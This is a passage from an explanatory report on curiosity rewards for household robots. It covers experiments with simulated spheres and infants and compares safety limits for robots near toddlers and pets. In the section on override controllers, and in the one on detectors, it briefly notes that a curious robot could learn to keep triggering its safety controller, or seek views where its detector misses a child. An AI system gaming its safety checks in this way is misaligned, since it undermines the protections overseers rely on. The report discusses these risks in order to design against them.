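where D is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation and an action, and α measures how smooth the rule is. At this rate, halving the reward takes 2^(2 + D/α) times as much data. If α is 1, that is 16 times as much for two dimensions and 4,096 times as much for ten. The rate applies to data collected at random, so a robot that chooses what to look at may do better. Still, it takes many more numbers to describe what a toddler is doing than whether a washing machine's door is shut.

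### When the models don't agree, or agree too soon

Even with enough data, the models may not agree if their networks are too small. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta describe a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. Where each key will land isn't truly random, but it is so hard to predict that an arm rewarded for error could play with the keys forever. They expect the models in an ensemble to settle on an average prediction, after which the arm would move on. But small networks have to trade accuracy in some situations for accuracy in others, and they may make different trade-offs. One might predict the toddler well near the ball and another near the parent. They would then keep disagreeing, and the robot would keep visiting the child without learning anything. If they all made the same trade-off, their predictions would agree and the robot would leave, even though a larger network could still have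 learned a lot.

Larger ensembles need more memory and computation. In the experiments of *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, compared with 2.65 million for a single model. Sekar and colleagues reduce these demands by using five small networks that share one world model, but all five then lack any information the world model leaves out. If its latent state omits where a child is looking, none of them can use the child's gaze to predict the next step.

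For their predictions to converge, the models also need a single best answer. Squared error provides one, the average, even when the average describes the outcomes poorly. Suppose the toddler between the ball and the parent is equally likely to step 30 centimetres left or right. All five models will learn to predict that the child stays in the middle, which almost never happens, and the reward will vanish.

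Now suppose that the designer trains the models on absolute error instead. If we ignore the child's wobble, the average error of a prediction f between −30 and 30 is

½(30 + f) + ½(30 − f) = 30

Every prediction in that range is equally good, so the five models could settle on five different ones and disagree forever. The robot would then keep being rewarded for watching a child decide where to go.

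Finally, the source has to keep behaving the same way. Disagreement depends only on what the models predict. If a toddler starts to run in a room that looks the same as before, the models may all still predict that the child will walk. The prediction error rises at once, but disagreement won't rise until the new outcomes enter the training data and make the models' predictions differ. This robot might notice the change later than one rewarded for prediction error.

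A designer could help the models keep up by deleting old data, but this limits n. If each situation comes up ten times a day and the robot deletes data after 30 days, n never exceeds 300. For the toddler, V then never falls below 4/300, or about 0.013. That is above the cutoff of 0.01, so the robot would never lose interest in the child.

### Information gain in practice

In theory, an agent that seeks information gain should stop exploring noise. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025), which tested two agents in simulated grid worlds, found that in practice such agents often confuse the two kinds of uncertainty.

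The first agent counted the outcomes of each action in each position. Its reward, information gain, was how much it expected the next outcome to change its predictions. Its world contained walls, lava that ended the episode, and ice on which it slipped at random. Over 10,000 steps, averaged across five runs, information gain led to the most thorough exploration of any reward tested. But the agent kept trying to predict how it would slip on the ice, and it often slid into the lava.

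This reward should eventually fade, since each new slip changes the counts less than the last. But it lasts much longer for ice than for an ordinary floor tile, which has only one outcome to learn. The agent's deaths may therefore show only that the reward fades slowly, not that it would have lasted forever.

The second agent learned a world model from images. Mantiuk and colleagues trained it in four kinds of grid, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. In the harmless random grid, where walls moved unpredictably, the agent saw a wide variety of images but seldom reached the goal because it stayed near its starting corner watching the walls.

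This agent's reward compares the world model's estimate of the current state before and after seeing the new image, which helps explain the result. A wall that moves at random changes that estimate every time, even if the model has nothing left to learn about it. The reward is therefore closer to prediction error than to information about the model's weights, and a designer who chose this shortcut to get rid of the noisy-TV problem could easily bring it back. Neither agent used ensemble disagreement, so the study doesn't show that ensembles fail in the same way.

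Mantiuk and colleagues also tried adding empowerment, a reward for being in situations where the agent's actions have varied and predictable effects. With both rewards, the first agent still explored most of its world but avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its movement there. With empowerment alone, it never left its starting position.

Rewarding empowerment might have a different effect around pets than rewarding disagreement. If a cat bolts every time the robot beeps and otherwise stays where it is, the models' predictions about the cat will soon agree, and rewarding disagreement will give the robot no reason to stay nearby. But the robot can control what the cat does by beeping, so an empowerment reward would encourage the robot to keep the cat within earshot.

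## Tests of curious agents among moving and responsive agents

In the household example, which used made-up numbers, a toddler held the robot's interest for longer than static did, even when the reward handled noise correctly. Two sets of simulations tested curious agents in similar situations. Kim and colleagues surrounded an agent with moving spheres, and Doyle and colleagues put one in a room with a caregiver who reacted to it. Their results seem to conflict. γ-Progress, the learning-progress reward that compares the newest world model with a running average of older ones, led to the strongest interest in animate agents in the sphere simulations but the weakest in the caregiver simulations.

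### A room full of spheres

The agent in the first study stood at the centre of a simulated room and could only turn. At each step it either stayed still or turned 12, 24, 48 or 96 degrees to the left or right. Each quarter of the room held some objects, such as a teddy bear or a surfboard, and either one sphere or two that interacted. The agent could see the activity in only one quarter at a time. The spheres had no faces or limbs, so only their movement could make one more interesting than another.

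Three kinds of sphere represented inanimate things. A static sphere never moved, a periodic sphere went back and forth between two points, and a noise sphere took steps of a fixed length in random directions. The animate spheres followed four programs, each with a predictable and a partly random version, for eight behaviours in all.

| Behaviour | Predictable version | Partly random version |
|---|---|---|
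| Reaching | A sphere visits the objects in a fixed order | It picks the next object at random |
| Chasing | One sphere chases another, which escapes to one of a few set places | It escapes to any place away from the chaser |
| Peekaboo | A sphere hides when the agent looks at it, peeks out if the agent keeps looking, and returns when the agent looks away | It peeks out in several different places |
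| Mimicry | One sphere moves at random and a second repeats its path after a delay | The second sphere copies imperfectly |

Of these behaviours, only peekaboo is contingent, meaning that it depends on what the curious agent does. The others continue unchanged whether or not the agent is watching.

Kim and colleagues tested one animate behaviour at a time in two rooms. The mixed room also had a static sphere, a periodic sphere and a noise sphere, while the noise-heavy room had three noise spheres. They compared γ-Progress with four other rewards: δ-progress with a lag of one update, random network distillation (RND), disagreement among three models, and prediction error. A sixth agent turned at random.

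### What the agents watched and what they learned

The table combines their two main results. Performance is the inverse of the final prediction error, divided by the random agent's result, so a value of 2 means half the random agent's error. This measure excludes the noise spheres, which no model could learn to predict. The last two columns count indifference and fixation on noise. An agent was indifferent if its split of attention between animate and inanimate spheres in the mixed room was within two standard deviations of the random agent's. It was fixated on noise if its ratio of animate to inanimate attention in the noise-heavy room was more than two standard deviations below the random agent's.

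| Reward | Performance, mixed room | Performance, noise-heavy room | Indifferent | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| δ-progress | 2.20 | 2.46 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| None (random turning) | 1 | 1 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

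The prediction-error and disagreement agents did worse than an agent that turned at random because they spent so much time on spheres from which they could learn nothing. The RND agent had a similar problem in half the cases. The noise sphere moved through a wider range of positions than anything else in the room, so the agent kept seeing it in places that still counted as new.

The average scores for γ-Progress are imprecise because the size of its advantage varied a lot, with standard errors of 3.57 and 5.29. Kim and colleagues also plotted only the best five of ten runs, which leaves out the runs where training went badly. The direction of the result is more consistent, since γ-Progress had the lowest final error for six of the eight behaviours in the mixed room and for all eight in the noise-heavy room.

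For a household, what the agents pay attention to matters more than their final prediction error. Agents rewarded with γ-Progress typically turned to the animate sphere early, watched it a lot, and then watched it less as their predictions became accurate. The reward stopped the agents from fixating on noise and shifted their attention to the animate spheres.

A regression on 371 runs estimates the size of this effect by predicting the ratio of time spent watching animate spheres to time spent watching noise. In the simplest case, with a sphere that visited objects in a fixed order, the predicted ratio for random turning was 0.80. γ-Progress raised it by 2.24, to about 3. Disagreement lowered it by 0.70 and prediction error lowered it by 0.79, which leaves almost no attention for the animate sphere. The regression accounts for only 44% of the variation between runs, so these are rough averages.

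In the regression, neither version of peekaboo attracted significantly more attention than simple reaching, although the agent could make the sphere hide just by looking at it. The two behaviours that did, mimicry and partly random chasing, each involved two spheres. The world model's error is a sum over all the spheres in view, so the agent may have had more to learn from a pair. If that is right, two children playing together would attract this kind of robot more than one child who reacted to it. However, a sphere that hides behind a doll is a very limited substitute for a responsive child, and the agent could provoke it only by looking.

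The loss of interest also depended on the spheres, whose programs never changed, unlike the behaviour of toddlers and cats.

### Why the ensemble kept watching noise

The result for disagreement is surprising, because the models in an ensemble should all learn to predict the average outcome and therefore agree. Kim and colleagues report that their three models did not converge on a single prediction for the noise spheres. They don't investigate why, but part of the reason may be the error that training minimised, which in their formula is the distance between a sphere's predicted and actual positions, not the square of that distance.

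Suppose a noise sphere takes a step of length s in a random direction, and a model predicts a point at a distance r from where the sphere is now. The best prediction is r = 0 under either measure, but the average errors are

squared distance: s² + r²

plain distance: about s + r²/(4s)

If r is half of s, the squared distance is 25% above its minimum, while the plain distance is only about 6% above. Training on plain distance therefore pulls the models together less strongly. If each model learns from n independent steps, the variance of their predictions is about s²/n with squared distance and 4s²/n with plain distance. With plain distance, the agent would need four times as much data to lose interest in the same noise.

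This would delay agreement but not prevent it, so it can't be the whole explanation. The models also predicted several time steps at once, and random steps add up over that span. Whatever the cause, the result shows that an ensemble may not ignore static even when in theory it should. Ensembles don't always fail, though, since those of Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta did better than prediction error when a television was on.

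### Watching and learning

The simulator gave the agents the position of every sphere in view, so they didn't have to find the spheres in a camera image. Kim and colleagues also gave the world model a separate network for each sphere or interacting pair, and specified in advance which spheres belonged together. They had first tried a single network for everything, but it didn't work. A home robot would have to work out for itself that the child and the dog are playing a game and that the curtain isn't involved.

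Architecture affected prediction but had no significant effect on attention in the regression, so the agents' interest in animate spheres seems to come mainly from the reward. A robot might keep watching a child even if its world model is poorly suited to predicting the child's behavior.

An agent's early attention also helped indicate how well it would predict by the end of training. Kim and colleagues sorted the agents' final results into high, medium and low, then tried to guess each agent's category from the first part of its training. For much of the training period, how long the agent had watched each kind of sphere was a better guide than its prediction errors so far. In a companion abstract, *Learning in Social Environments with Curious Neural Agents*, Sano, De Freitas and colleagues call the preference for animate spheres a key driver of performance.

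This is plausible, as an agent can't learn much about a sphere it never looks at. But the researchers didn't vary attention separately from the reward. An experiment could force some agents rewarded with γ-Progress to look away from the animate sphere and measure how much worse they became at predicting it. The result would matter to anyone who wanted a robot to watch people less, because a robot that rarely looks at a toddler may also be bad at predicting where the toddler will step.

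Kim and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which twelve adults wore eye trackers while small ball-shaped robots stayed still or moved in periodic, random or animate ways. The adults quickly looked at the animate robots and favoured them over the others. The agents rewarded with γ-Progress had a similar pattern of attention. The researchers consider the pilot too limited to show which reward best describes human attention, and it did not test a robot's interest in people.

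### A caregiver who responds to pointing

An agent that can only turn its head cannot hover or probe. The simulated infant in the study by Doyle and colleagues could turn, move forwards or backwards, and rotate the shoulder and elbow of each arm. It saw whatever lay within 120 degrees in front of it, and it could hit the two balls in the room with its arms. Like the agent among the spheres, it received positions and speeds, not images.

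The caregiver began each episode by standing and watching the infant. If the infant faced the caregiver or a ball and held an arm straight out for half a second, the caregiver treated this as pointing and started one of three games. Pointing at the caregiver started hide-and-seek, in which the caregiver moved behind the infant and moved again whenever the infant found it. Pointing at the pink ball made the caregiver roll it to the infant. Pointing at the green ball made the caregiver throw it around the room, fetch it and throw it again. If the infant never pointed, the caregiver watched until the episode ended after 200 simulated seconds.

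Each infant trained for 20 million steps, which is 10,000 episodes or about 23 days of simulated time. It received no reward for pointing or playing. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the infant started each game, averaged over three runs for each reward.

| Reward | Hide-and-seek | Rolling | Throwing | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random action) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
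| Disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| RND | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| δ-progress | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| γ-Progress | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

RND and disagreement led to significantly more games than random action or either kind of learning progress. RND also led to significantly more games than prediction error, but the difference between disagreement and prediction error may be due to chance.

The total for prediction error makes that infant seem more sociable than it was. Most of its games were rolling games, and it kept knocking the ball from one arm to the other. It used the caregiver to get balls. Doyle and colleagues regard this as a case of the noisy-TV problem.

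The infant trained with RND kept a fairly steady mix of games throughout training, while the one trained with disagreement favoured different games at different times. A family might therefore find a robot rewarded for disagreement harder to get used to, because its favourite activity could change from one week to the next. This is an inference from three runs with a scripted partner, though the patterns were consistent across the runs.

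Doyle and colleagues also measured how evenly each infant covered the room, on a scale where 100 means it visited every part equally. Random action scored 5, because steps forwards and backwards tend to cancel out. γ-Progress scored 38, prediction error 45, RND 87 and disagreement 93. The infants that started the most games also covered the room most evenly, so they weren't simply staying at the caregiver's side.

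### When the caregiver seldom responds

In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues varied how often the caregiver responded. At the start of each episode, a random draw decided whether pointing would have any effect. The chance that it would was 1%, 5%, 20%, 80%, 95% or 99%, depending on the run. All the infants used disagreement as their reward and trained for 10 million steps.

The researchers then tested the world models on experiences that other infants had collected with very responsive or very unresponsive caregivers. They measured prediction error separately for the infant's own body, each of the two balls and the caregiver. When the caregiver seldom responded, the cases that were hard to predict mostly involved the infant's own body. When the caregiver nearly always responded, the infant's body became easier to predict, and the balls and the caregiver became harder.

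This is because an infant with no one to play with spent its time exploring its own arms and movements. A responsive caregiver gave it flying balls and a moving person to learn about. Infants raised by responsive caregivers also became much better at predicting such scenes, though they were slightly worse at predicting the balls and the caregiver in scenes with little interaction.

This is the best evidence here that a partner's responses can shape what a curious agent learns, but it doesn't show that ignoring a robot would make it go away. The results concern prediction errors, not how often the infant pointed, and the chance of a response stayed the same throughout each run. Nobody tested what an infant would do if a responsive caregiver stopped responding, which is closer to the case of a parent getting tired of the robot.

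### Why γ-Progress gave opposite results

The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured how long the agent looked, while Doyle and colleagues counted episodes in which the infant started a game. Half a second of pointing counted as starting a game, so an infant that pointed once and then ignored the caregiver scored the same as one that played for three minutes, while an infant that watched the caregiver without raising an arm scored zero.

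The partners also behaved differently before the agent did anything. The animate spheres moved from the start, except the peekaboo sphere, which waited for the agent to look at it. An agent therefore had something to learn as soon as it turned toward them. The caregiver stood still until the infant pointed. A motionless caregiver is as easy to predict as a chair, so an infant rewarded for learning progress soon has no reason to pay attention to it. The infant first had to discover the games by accident.

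RND and disagreement make such accidents more likely because they reward the infant for getting into positions that it hasn't tried or whose results its models predict differently, so it eventually holds an arm out towards a ball. Progress rewards the infant only for improvement that has already begun. This account fits the measurements of how widely the infants moved, although Doyle and colleagues didn't test it directly. They could have tested it by having the caregiver start games without being asked.

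γ-Progress still did worse than random action, which is odd. The layout of the room may partly explain the random infant's score. That infant hardly moved from its starting place, and 30 of its 39 percentage points came from hide-and-seek, which it could start by raising an arm while facing the caregiver. If it began each episode roughly facing the caregiver, any reward that taught it to turn elsewhere would have led to fewer accidental games. The 14% would then mean that γ-Progress drew the infant to something else, not that it made the infant avoid people.

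Boredom after successful learning is unlikely to be the main explanation. If the infant had learned the games quickly and then got bored with them, as the agents among the spheres did, its short burst of interest at the start would barely show in the percentages, which cover the whole of training. But an infant that had mastered the games should also have been good at predicting them. In tests on experiences that other curious infants had collected, the world models trained with γ-Progress did significantly worse than those trained with RND or disagreement.

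Technical differences may have contributed too. In the experiments with spheres, the older model in γ-Progress lagged by about 2,000 updates, or 8,000 steps in the room. Kim and colleagues found that somewhat longer lags worked equally well there, but the same lag may not suit an infant that is also learning to use its arms. The two studies also trained the policy with different algorithms. In the first study, the agent started out acting almost entirely at random and gradually shifted to following its reward over nearly 10,000 steps, so it saw every part of the room before it developed preferences.

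Chance is a weaker explanation. There were only three runs, but the standard error for γ-Progress was three percentage points, which is small compared with the 25-point gap between it and random action. But the studies aren't fully independent, because Sano, Haber and Yamins worked on both. The second is more an extension by the same group than an outside replication.

### Why disagreement gave opposite results

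Disagreement is easier to explain, because the infant's room contained nothing like the noise spheres that would have occupied a disagreement-driven agent in the sphere tests. The caregiver chose some of its hiding places freely and the balls bounced in complicated ways, but nothing moved purely at random all the time. The absence of noise also explains the results for prediction error. Agents driven by it ignored the animate spheres when noise was available, but in the infant's room it led the infant to start games in 73% of episodes.

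The ensembles also differed in size, with three models in the first study and ten in the second. With only three, the reward is a rough measure of how uncertain the models are. If their predictions have a bell-shaped spread, the standard deviation of the measured variance is as large as its average with three models, and a bit less than half its average with ten. This imprecision affects every sphere, so it would make the agent's attention more erratic without making it prefer noise. Ensemble size is probably less important than the absence of a noise source.

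Finally, the infants' world models were trained with squared error, which pulls predictions towards a common average more strongly than plain distance does. Finding out which difference mattered would require adding a noise sphere to the infant's room and running the ensemble with both kinds of error.

Neither study measured how close the agent came to its partner. The watching agent couldn't move, and in hide-and-seek the caregiver kept coming up behind the infant. The studies therefore provide evidence about attention and provoking a response, but hardly any about hovering. The caregiver also never got tired, hurt or annoyed, so the infant couldn't learn that some partners would rather be left alone.

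### Faces in a television comedy

Gordon (2019), in *Social behaviour as an emergent property of embodied curiosity*, argues more broadly that a curious robot exploring a human-like environment will develop in stages that resemble a baby's and end in social behaviour. He says the robot will learn to detect faces, to track them and to make facial expressions that attract attention. He concludes, more cautiously, that curiosity "may be the progenitor of many social behaviours" when the surroundings are social.

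An earlier experiment shows how an interest in faces could arise. Barkan and Gordon (2018), in *Deep Curiosity Loops in Social Environments*, trained an agent on the first eight seasons of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and tested it on the next two. They cut the episodes into 7,855 shots with little camera movement and reduced them to five frames a second. The agent had no body. At each step, it could only keep a small window in place on the picture or shift it up, down, left or right. Its reward was the error in predicting the next frame.

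The world model was a single layer of a neural network, and it learned little more than to predict that the next frame would look like the current one. Its errors were therefore largest where something moved, which in a sitcom is mostly faces and hands. Barkan and Gordon compared successive frames and found that the picture changed more inside faces than outside them in all but three cases. The agent learned to expect high rewards at faces and hands and to shift its window towards them, without being given any information about what a face was.

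This supports the idea that prediction error can draw an agent to people without any built-in interest in them. But the experiment made that outcome very likely. The researchers chose a programme about people talking, and they removed captions and shots with a lot of camera movement, which would have offered other sources of change. The world model was also too simple to learn how faces move, so the reward never faded, as it might have with a better model. In effect, the agent had learned to look for motion. In a living room, it would look at a moving curtain just as much as at a person, and at a screen of static even more.

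The film also played on regardless of what the agent did, so the agent could follow a face across the picture but could not get an actor to look back. The experiment therefore did not test whether curiosity would lead a robot to seek attention, which is the part of Gordon's argument closest to probing.

Gordon presents the social behaviours as an achievement. Kim and colleagues treat interest in animate spheres similarly, and Doyle and colleagues call RND and disagreement the most successful rewards partly because they started the most games. That makes sense for researchers who want to understand how infants learn or build a machine that can predict people, but someone who wants a robot to fold laundry would judge the same results differently. Weatherwax, in *The Case of the Curious Robot*, points to possible risks when people don't expect or want a robot to be curious, especially when it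 already has work to do.

### Real robots and real people

Gordon had also worked with a robot that learned to hold people's attention. MIT Media Lab's *Socially Learning Robot* describes SoLeRo, which tried out facial expressions on passers-by at a street fair during the World Science Festival. It measured engagement by using a depth sensor to count the nearby faces looking at it. By trial and error, the robot learned that people were less likely to leave when it looked sad. Gordon and Breazeal published the work in 2014 in a paper with "No One Leaves a Sad DragonBot" in its title.

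The robot and its audience were both real, so this was a more realistic test of attention-seeking than any of the simulations. But the designers rewarded the robot for keeping people close and looking at it, not for curiosity, so it is unsurprising that it learned to do so. If Gordon's claim about attention-grabbing expressions rests on experiments like this one, those experiments show that a robot can learn such behaviour, but not that curiosity alone would produce it.

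A robot rewarded for prediction error might still discover the sad face by accident, since people's reactions to it are hard to predict. The expression would earn less reward as those reactions became familiar. The robot at the fair had no such decline built into its reward, which depended on the number of faces rather than how surprising they were.

Later work has moved towards robots that combine curiosity with social skills. *Expressive Cognitive Architecture for a Curious Social Robot* describes a robot that uses words and gestures to tell people why its curiosity led it to choose a task. The paper also notes that most studies of artificial curiosity focus on a game or on the robot itself, and that only a few include social interaction.

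Kim and colleagues wanted to try their system on a real robot once the system could work from camera images and remember who had left its view. Until someone does this, the closest physical tests are those of the AIBO robot dog, which met no people or animals while it learned, and the ball-shaped robot, which met people but had no camera to look for them.

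## Limits on a robot's curiosity about living beings

A curiosity reward ranks what a robot could learn about but doesn't limit what the robot may do to learn it. Neither learning progress nor disagreement would stop a robot from waking a toddler to see what happens, so designers have to set those limits separately. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*. One algorithm picks places worth visiting without regard to safety, and theirs works out how to reach them without crossing a safety limit.

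Some limits on curiosity about people and animals change the reward. Others restrict what the robot does, whatever the reward is.

### Leaving living beings out of the reward

The most direct change is to stop rewarding the robot for errors about living beings. A detector marks the parts of the camera image that show a person or an animal, and the program adds up the error over the rest:

r_int = Σ(1 − M_i)·e_i

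Here e_i is the error at point i of the image, and M_i is 1 if the detector marks that point and 0 if it doesn't. With a perfect detector, the robot gets no reward from the toddler.

Real detectors miss things, so suppose the one in the invented household misses the toddler in 5% of images. The robot still receives 5% of the toddler's error on average, which is 0.6 at first and 0.2 in the long run. The washing machine's error never falls below 0.1, so with the television off the robot would still end up with the toddler. The washing machine would become more rewarding only if the detector missed the toddler in fewer than one image in 40.

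The detector will also miss living beings more often in some situations than in others. It may reliably find standing adults but fail on a crawling child or a cat under a blanket, and the robot then gets its full curiosity reward again. Training would reinforce any behavior that leads to such views, including moving to where a sofa hides half the child.

Memory could help with the cat under the blanket. Tsai and colleagues argue that when the evidence behind a safety restriction is missing or out of date, the restriction should stay active until the robot checks again. They cite other researchers' system, tried on a real robot arm, that remembers objects after they leave view. A robot with this kind of memory could treat the blanket as a cat until it saw the cat somewhere else. This works only if the robot saw the cat crawl under the blanket.

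Even if a detector finds every living being perfectly, the mask doesn't cover the things they move. If a toddler throws a ball, the mask covers the child but not the ball, and the robot may stay nearby to watch where the ball goes. A designer can widen the mask to include anything a person is holding or has just touched, but in a busy playroom that might leave the robot very little to be curious about.

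### A penalty for closeness

A designer can subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every time step the robot spends within, say, a metre of a living being. The right amount is hard to choose because the reward it has to outweigh changes as the robot learns.

With β at 0.1, the robot in the invented household receives a reward of 1.2 per step from the toddler at first and 0.4 later. The table shows how much of that reward remains after two different penalties, treating each visit as one step.

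| Visits so far | Error | Curiosity reward | After a penalty of 0.5 | After a penalty of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.20 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 6.79 | 0.68 | 0.18 | −0.62 |
| 30 | 4.34 | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.87 |
| Very many | 4 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.90 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the robot still gains by standing beside the toddler for the first 20 visits. After that, it gains more by staying away. If the child then learns to run and the error returns to 12, the penalty fails for another 20 visits. This kind of penalty is weakest when a child has just learned a new skill. For a child who has just started to walk, that is also when falls are most common.

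A penalty of 1.3 works throughout but also discourages useful work. Once the child is very familiar, the robot loses 1.8 points for taking two steps within a metre of the child, even after counting the curiosity reward. If picking up the toys earns one point, the robot will leave them on the floor whenever the toddler is sitting among them.

The right size for the penalty also depends on the kind of curiosity. Under one-step learning progress, the first visit lowers the toddler's error by 0.8, which adds a reward of 0.08 when β is 0.1, so a penalty of 0.5 would be more than enough from the start. But if the robot compares its world model with a version from ten visits earlier, the reward can reach 0.52, and the same penalty is briefly too small. A designer who changed the lag would have to check the penalty again.

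*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) concludes from earlier research that penalties make mistakes rarer but don't prevent them. A penalty discourages the robot from repeating a mistake but doesn't block any action. A robot that learns only from its own experience has to come too close to a child before it can learn from the penalty.

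### A limit on total closeness

Instead of fixing the penalty, a designer can fix how much closeness to allow and let the training algorithm find a penalty that achieves it. The robot's problem becomes

maximise E[Σ(r_task + β·r_int)]

subject to E[Σc] ≤ d

The sums run over a period such as a day. c is the cost at each step, and d is the highest total cost allowed on average. If c is 1 for every second the robot spends within a metre of someone who hasn't invited it, and d is 10, the robot may spend an average of up to ten seconds a day that close uninvited.

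A common way to solve such a problem is to subtract λ·c from the reward and keep adjusting λ. λ rises while the robot exceeds its limit and falls when the robot stays well below it. In the household, λ would have to rise above about 1.2 at first and could later drop towards 0.4, so the designer wouldn't have to guess either number.

However, adjusting λ takes time. If the toddler starts to run and the reward for watching jumps from 0.4 to 1.2, the robot will hover until λ has risen enough to offset the larger reward. Shinde and colleagues point out that methods of this type aim for a safe final policy and don't guarantee safety while the robot is learning. A curious robot that keeps learning in the home never reaches a final policy. Adjusting λ can also disrupt training. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tried a varying multiplier when they trained a safety policy for simulated robots, but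 training became too unstable, so they kept the multiplier fixed.

A limit on the average also allows some days far above the limit. The robot could spend 100 seconds beside the toddler one day in ten, keep away on the other nine, and still average ten seconds a day.

The sum can hide even more if the cost can be negative. Suppose a designer sets the cost to 1 minus the distance in metres, which makes it negative beyond one metre. A step at 20 centimetres has a cost of 0.8, and a step at 1.8 metres has a cost of −0.8. The total is zero, although the robot has been within reach of the child's face. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues avoid this offsetting by training on the highest future cost instead of the sum. By that measure the same two steps score 0.8, and time spent at a distance can't lower the score.

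### What a hard limit should forbid

A hard limit rules out certain situations altogether, and the main difficulty is deciding which ones. A robot can't always stay a metre away from a toddler, because toddlers walk up to things. A more workable rule is that the robot may not approach a child unless someone has asked it to, and must keep its arms still when a child comes close.

A robot that this rule stops from approaching can still beep, flash a light or wave a toy until the child comes to it. Doyle and colleagues' simulated infants did something similar when they pointed at a ball and the caregiver joined in. To prevent probing from across the room, the limit has to cover movement and also sounds and gestures that serve no task. It should also keep the robot out of doorways that a cat may need to use, since a robot can corner a cat from 1.2 metres away without breaking a one-metre rule.

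A robot can also harm someone through an object while staying outside a distance limit. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, a robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm never comes near the pitcher, but the cord drags it off the table. Similarly, a robot that tugged at a blanket to see what would happen could topple a toddler sitting on the other end, even if it stayed more than a metre away from the child.

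### A controller that can overrule the policy

A designer can also leave the curious policy unchanged and add a separate controller that checks each action before the robot carries it out. The policy's reward can then favor touching a toddler, however strongly, as long as the controller blocks the attempt.

In the system that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues built, an exploring policy and a safety policy each propose an action at every step. The researchers first train the safety policy in simulation, along with networks that estimate how well it could still prevent a failure. These estimates cover a range of possible outcomes, so the system can base its decision on, for example, the worst 10%. The safety policy takes control if it might soon be unable to prevent a failure. Otherwise the exploring policy acts.

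Tests of the system used a simulated cart balancing a pole and a simulated drone. An agent that does nothing fails at both, so the safety policy had to steer out of danger rather than stop. The agents explored a substantial part of the space of possible goals and made far fewer mistakes than agents trained in the usual way.

Humanoid robots also need something safer than an emergency stop that cuts their power. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports a talk by Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, who explained that a robot that has to balance can fall over if it loses power. Cutting the power beside a crawling baby could be the worst choice, so the controller would have to keep the robot upright while it backed away.

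The results may not carry over to living beings. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues could train their safety policy once and use it everywhere because a pole falls the same way wherever the cart is. A policy for safety around toddlers would need training with simulated toddlers, and a real child might behave in ways the simulation didn't include.

Shinde and colleagues deal more directly with places whose safety the robot doesn't yet know. Their robot begins in a set of states known to be safe and gradually enlarges it. It adds a state only if that state appears to be within the safety limit and the robot can get there safely and get back, even when its movements don't go exactly as planned. Around pets, requiring a way back could keep a robot from following a cat into a narrow bathroom if the only way out led past the cat.

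The method was tested in simulation and demonstrated on a real robot arm handling unknown objects. It assumes that the robot can observe the complete state of its surroundings and that similar states are about equally safe. The first assumption fails when the robot can't see a cat under a blanket. The second is doubtful for animals, since a sleeping cat and one about to bolt can look much the same. The method also estimates a fixed safety function, but a dog may tolerate the robot in the morning and growl at it in the evening.

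Other controllers adapt to the situation. Tsai and colleagues describe experiments in which a safety filter restricted a robot arm differently depending on whether it carried a dry sponge or a cup of water. A filter could in principle apply stricter limits near a baby than near an adult, though those experiments concerned objects.

Curiosity might also draw a robot to the controller. Suppose the policy chooses to reach for the cat, the controller moves the arm back, and the world model receives only the action that the policy chose. Whenever the model fails to predict the override, prediction-error curiosity will reward the robot, which could then keep triggering overrides. To prevent this, the designer can train the world model on the action the robot carried out and give no curiosity reward for steps on which the controller took over.

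Tsai and colleagues assume that the rest of the robot's software cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot still has enough information, time and control to act safely. A safety mechanism that never detects a child lacks that information, so the robot still needs a good detector.

### Exploring when nobody is there

The robot could explore only in empty rooms, with β set to zero whenever a person or an animal is present, so that it has no one to hover near. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that a robot can learn a good deal from objects alone. In one set of simulated tasks, their robot system succeeded 43.8% of the time after a period of play, compared with 23.2% for a simpler system that hadn't played. In another set, success rose from 21% to 38%. When the researchers gave the simpler system the skills learned in play, its success on real-world tasks rose by 8.8 percentage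 points. The tests involved drawers, doors and household objects, but no people.

Limiting a robot's exploration to empty rooms is weak protection because the robot can't always tell whether a room is empty. Its camera could miss a cat under a blanket, and people walk in without warning. The robot would have to stop exploring as soon as someone appeared, and it could still keep any habits that the curiosity reward had already strengthened.

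Keeping the robot behind a closed door solves much of this problem. An owner can check that the cat isn't in the laundry room, then shut the robot in to practise with the towels. This is probably the most dependable of the limits described here, because it doesn't rely on the robot's detector or the size of a penalty. However, it depends on the owner and suits a house with a spare room better than a one-room flat.

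### What safety standards cover

Makers of home robots can also follow safety standards, which are voluntary unless a customer or regulator demands them. The closest fit is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers limits on speed and force, monitoring of protected spaces around the robot, and the difference between allowed and unintended contact.

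A second edition of ISO 13482 is coming and may already be out. National standards bodies voted on a draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, in 2024. ISO registered a final draft in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. However, a webinar page from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to a 2026 edition.

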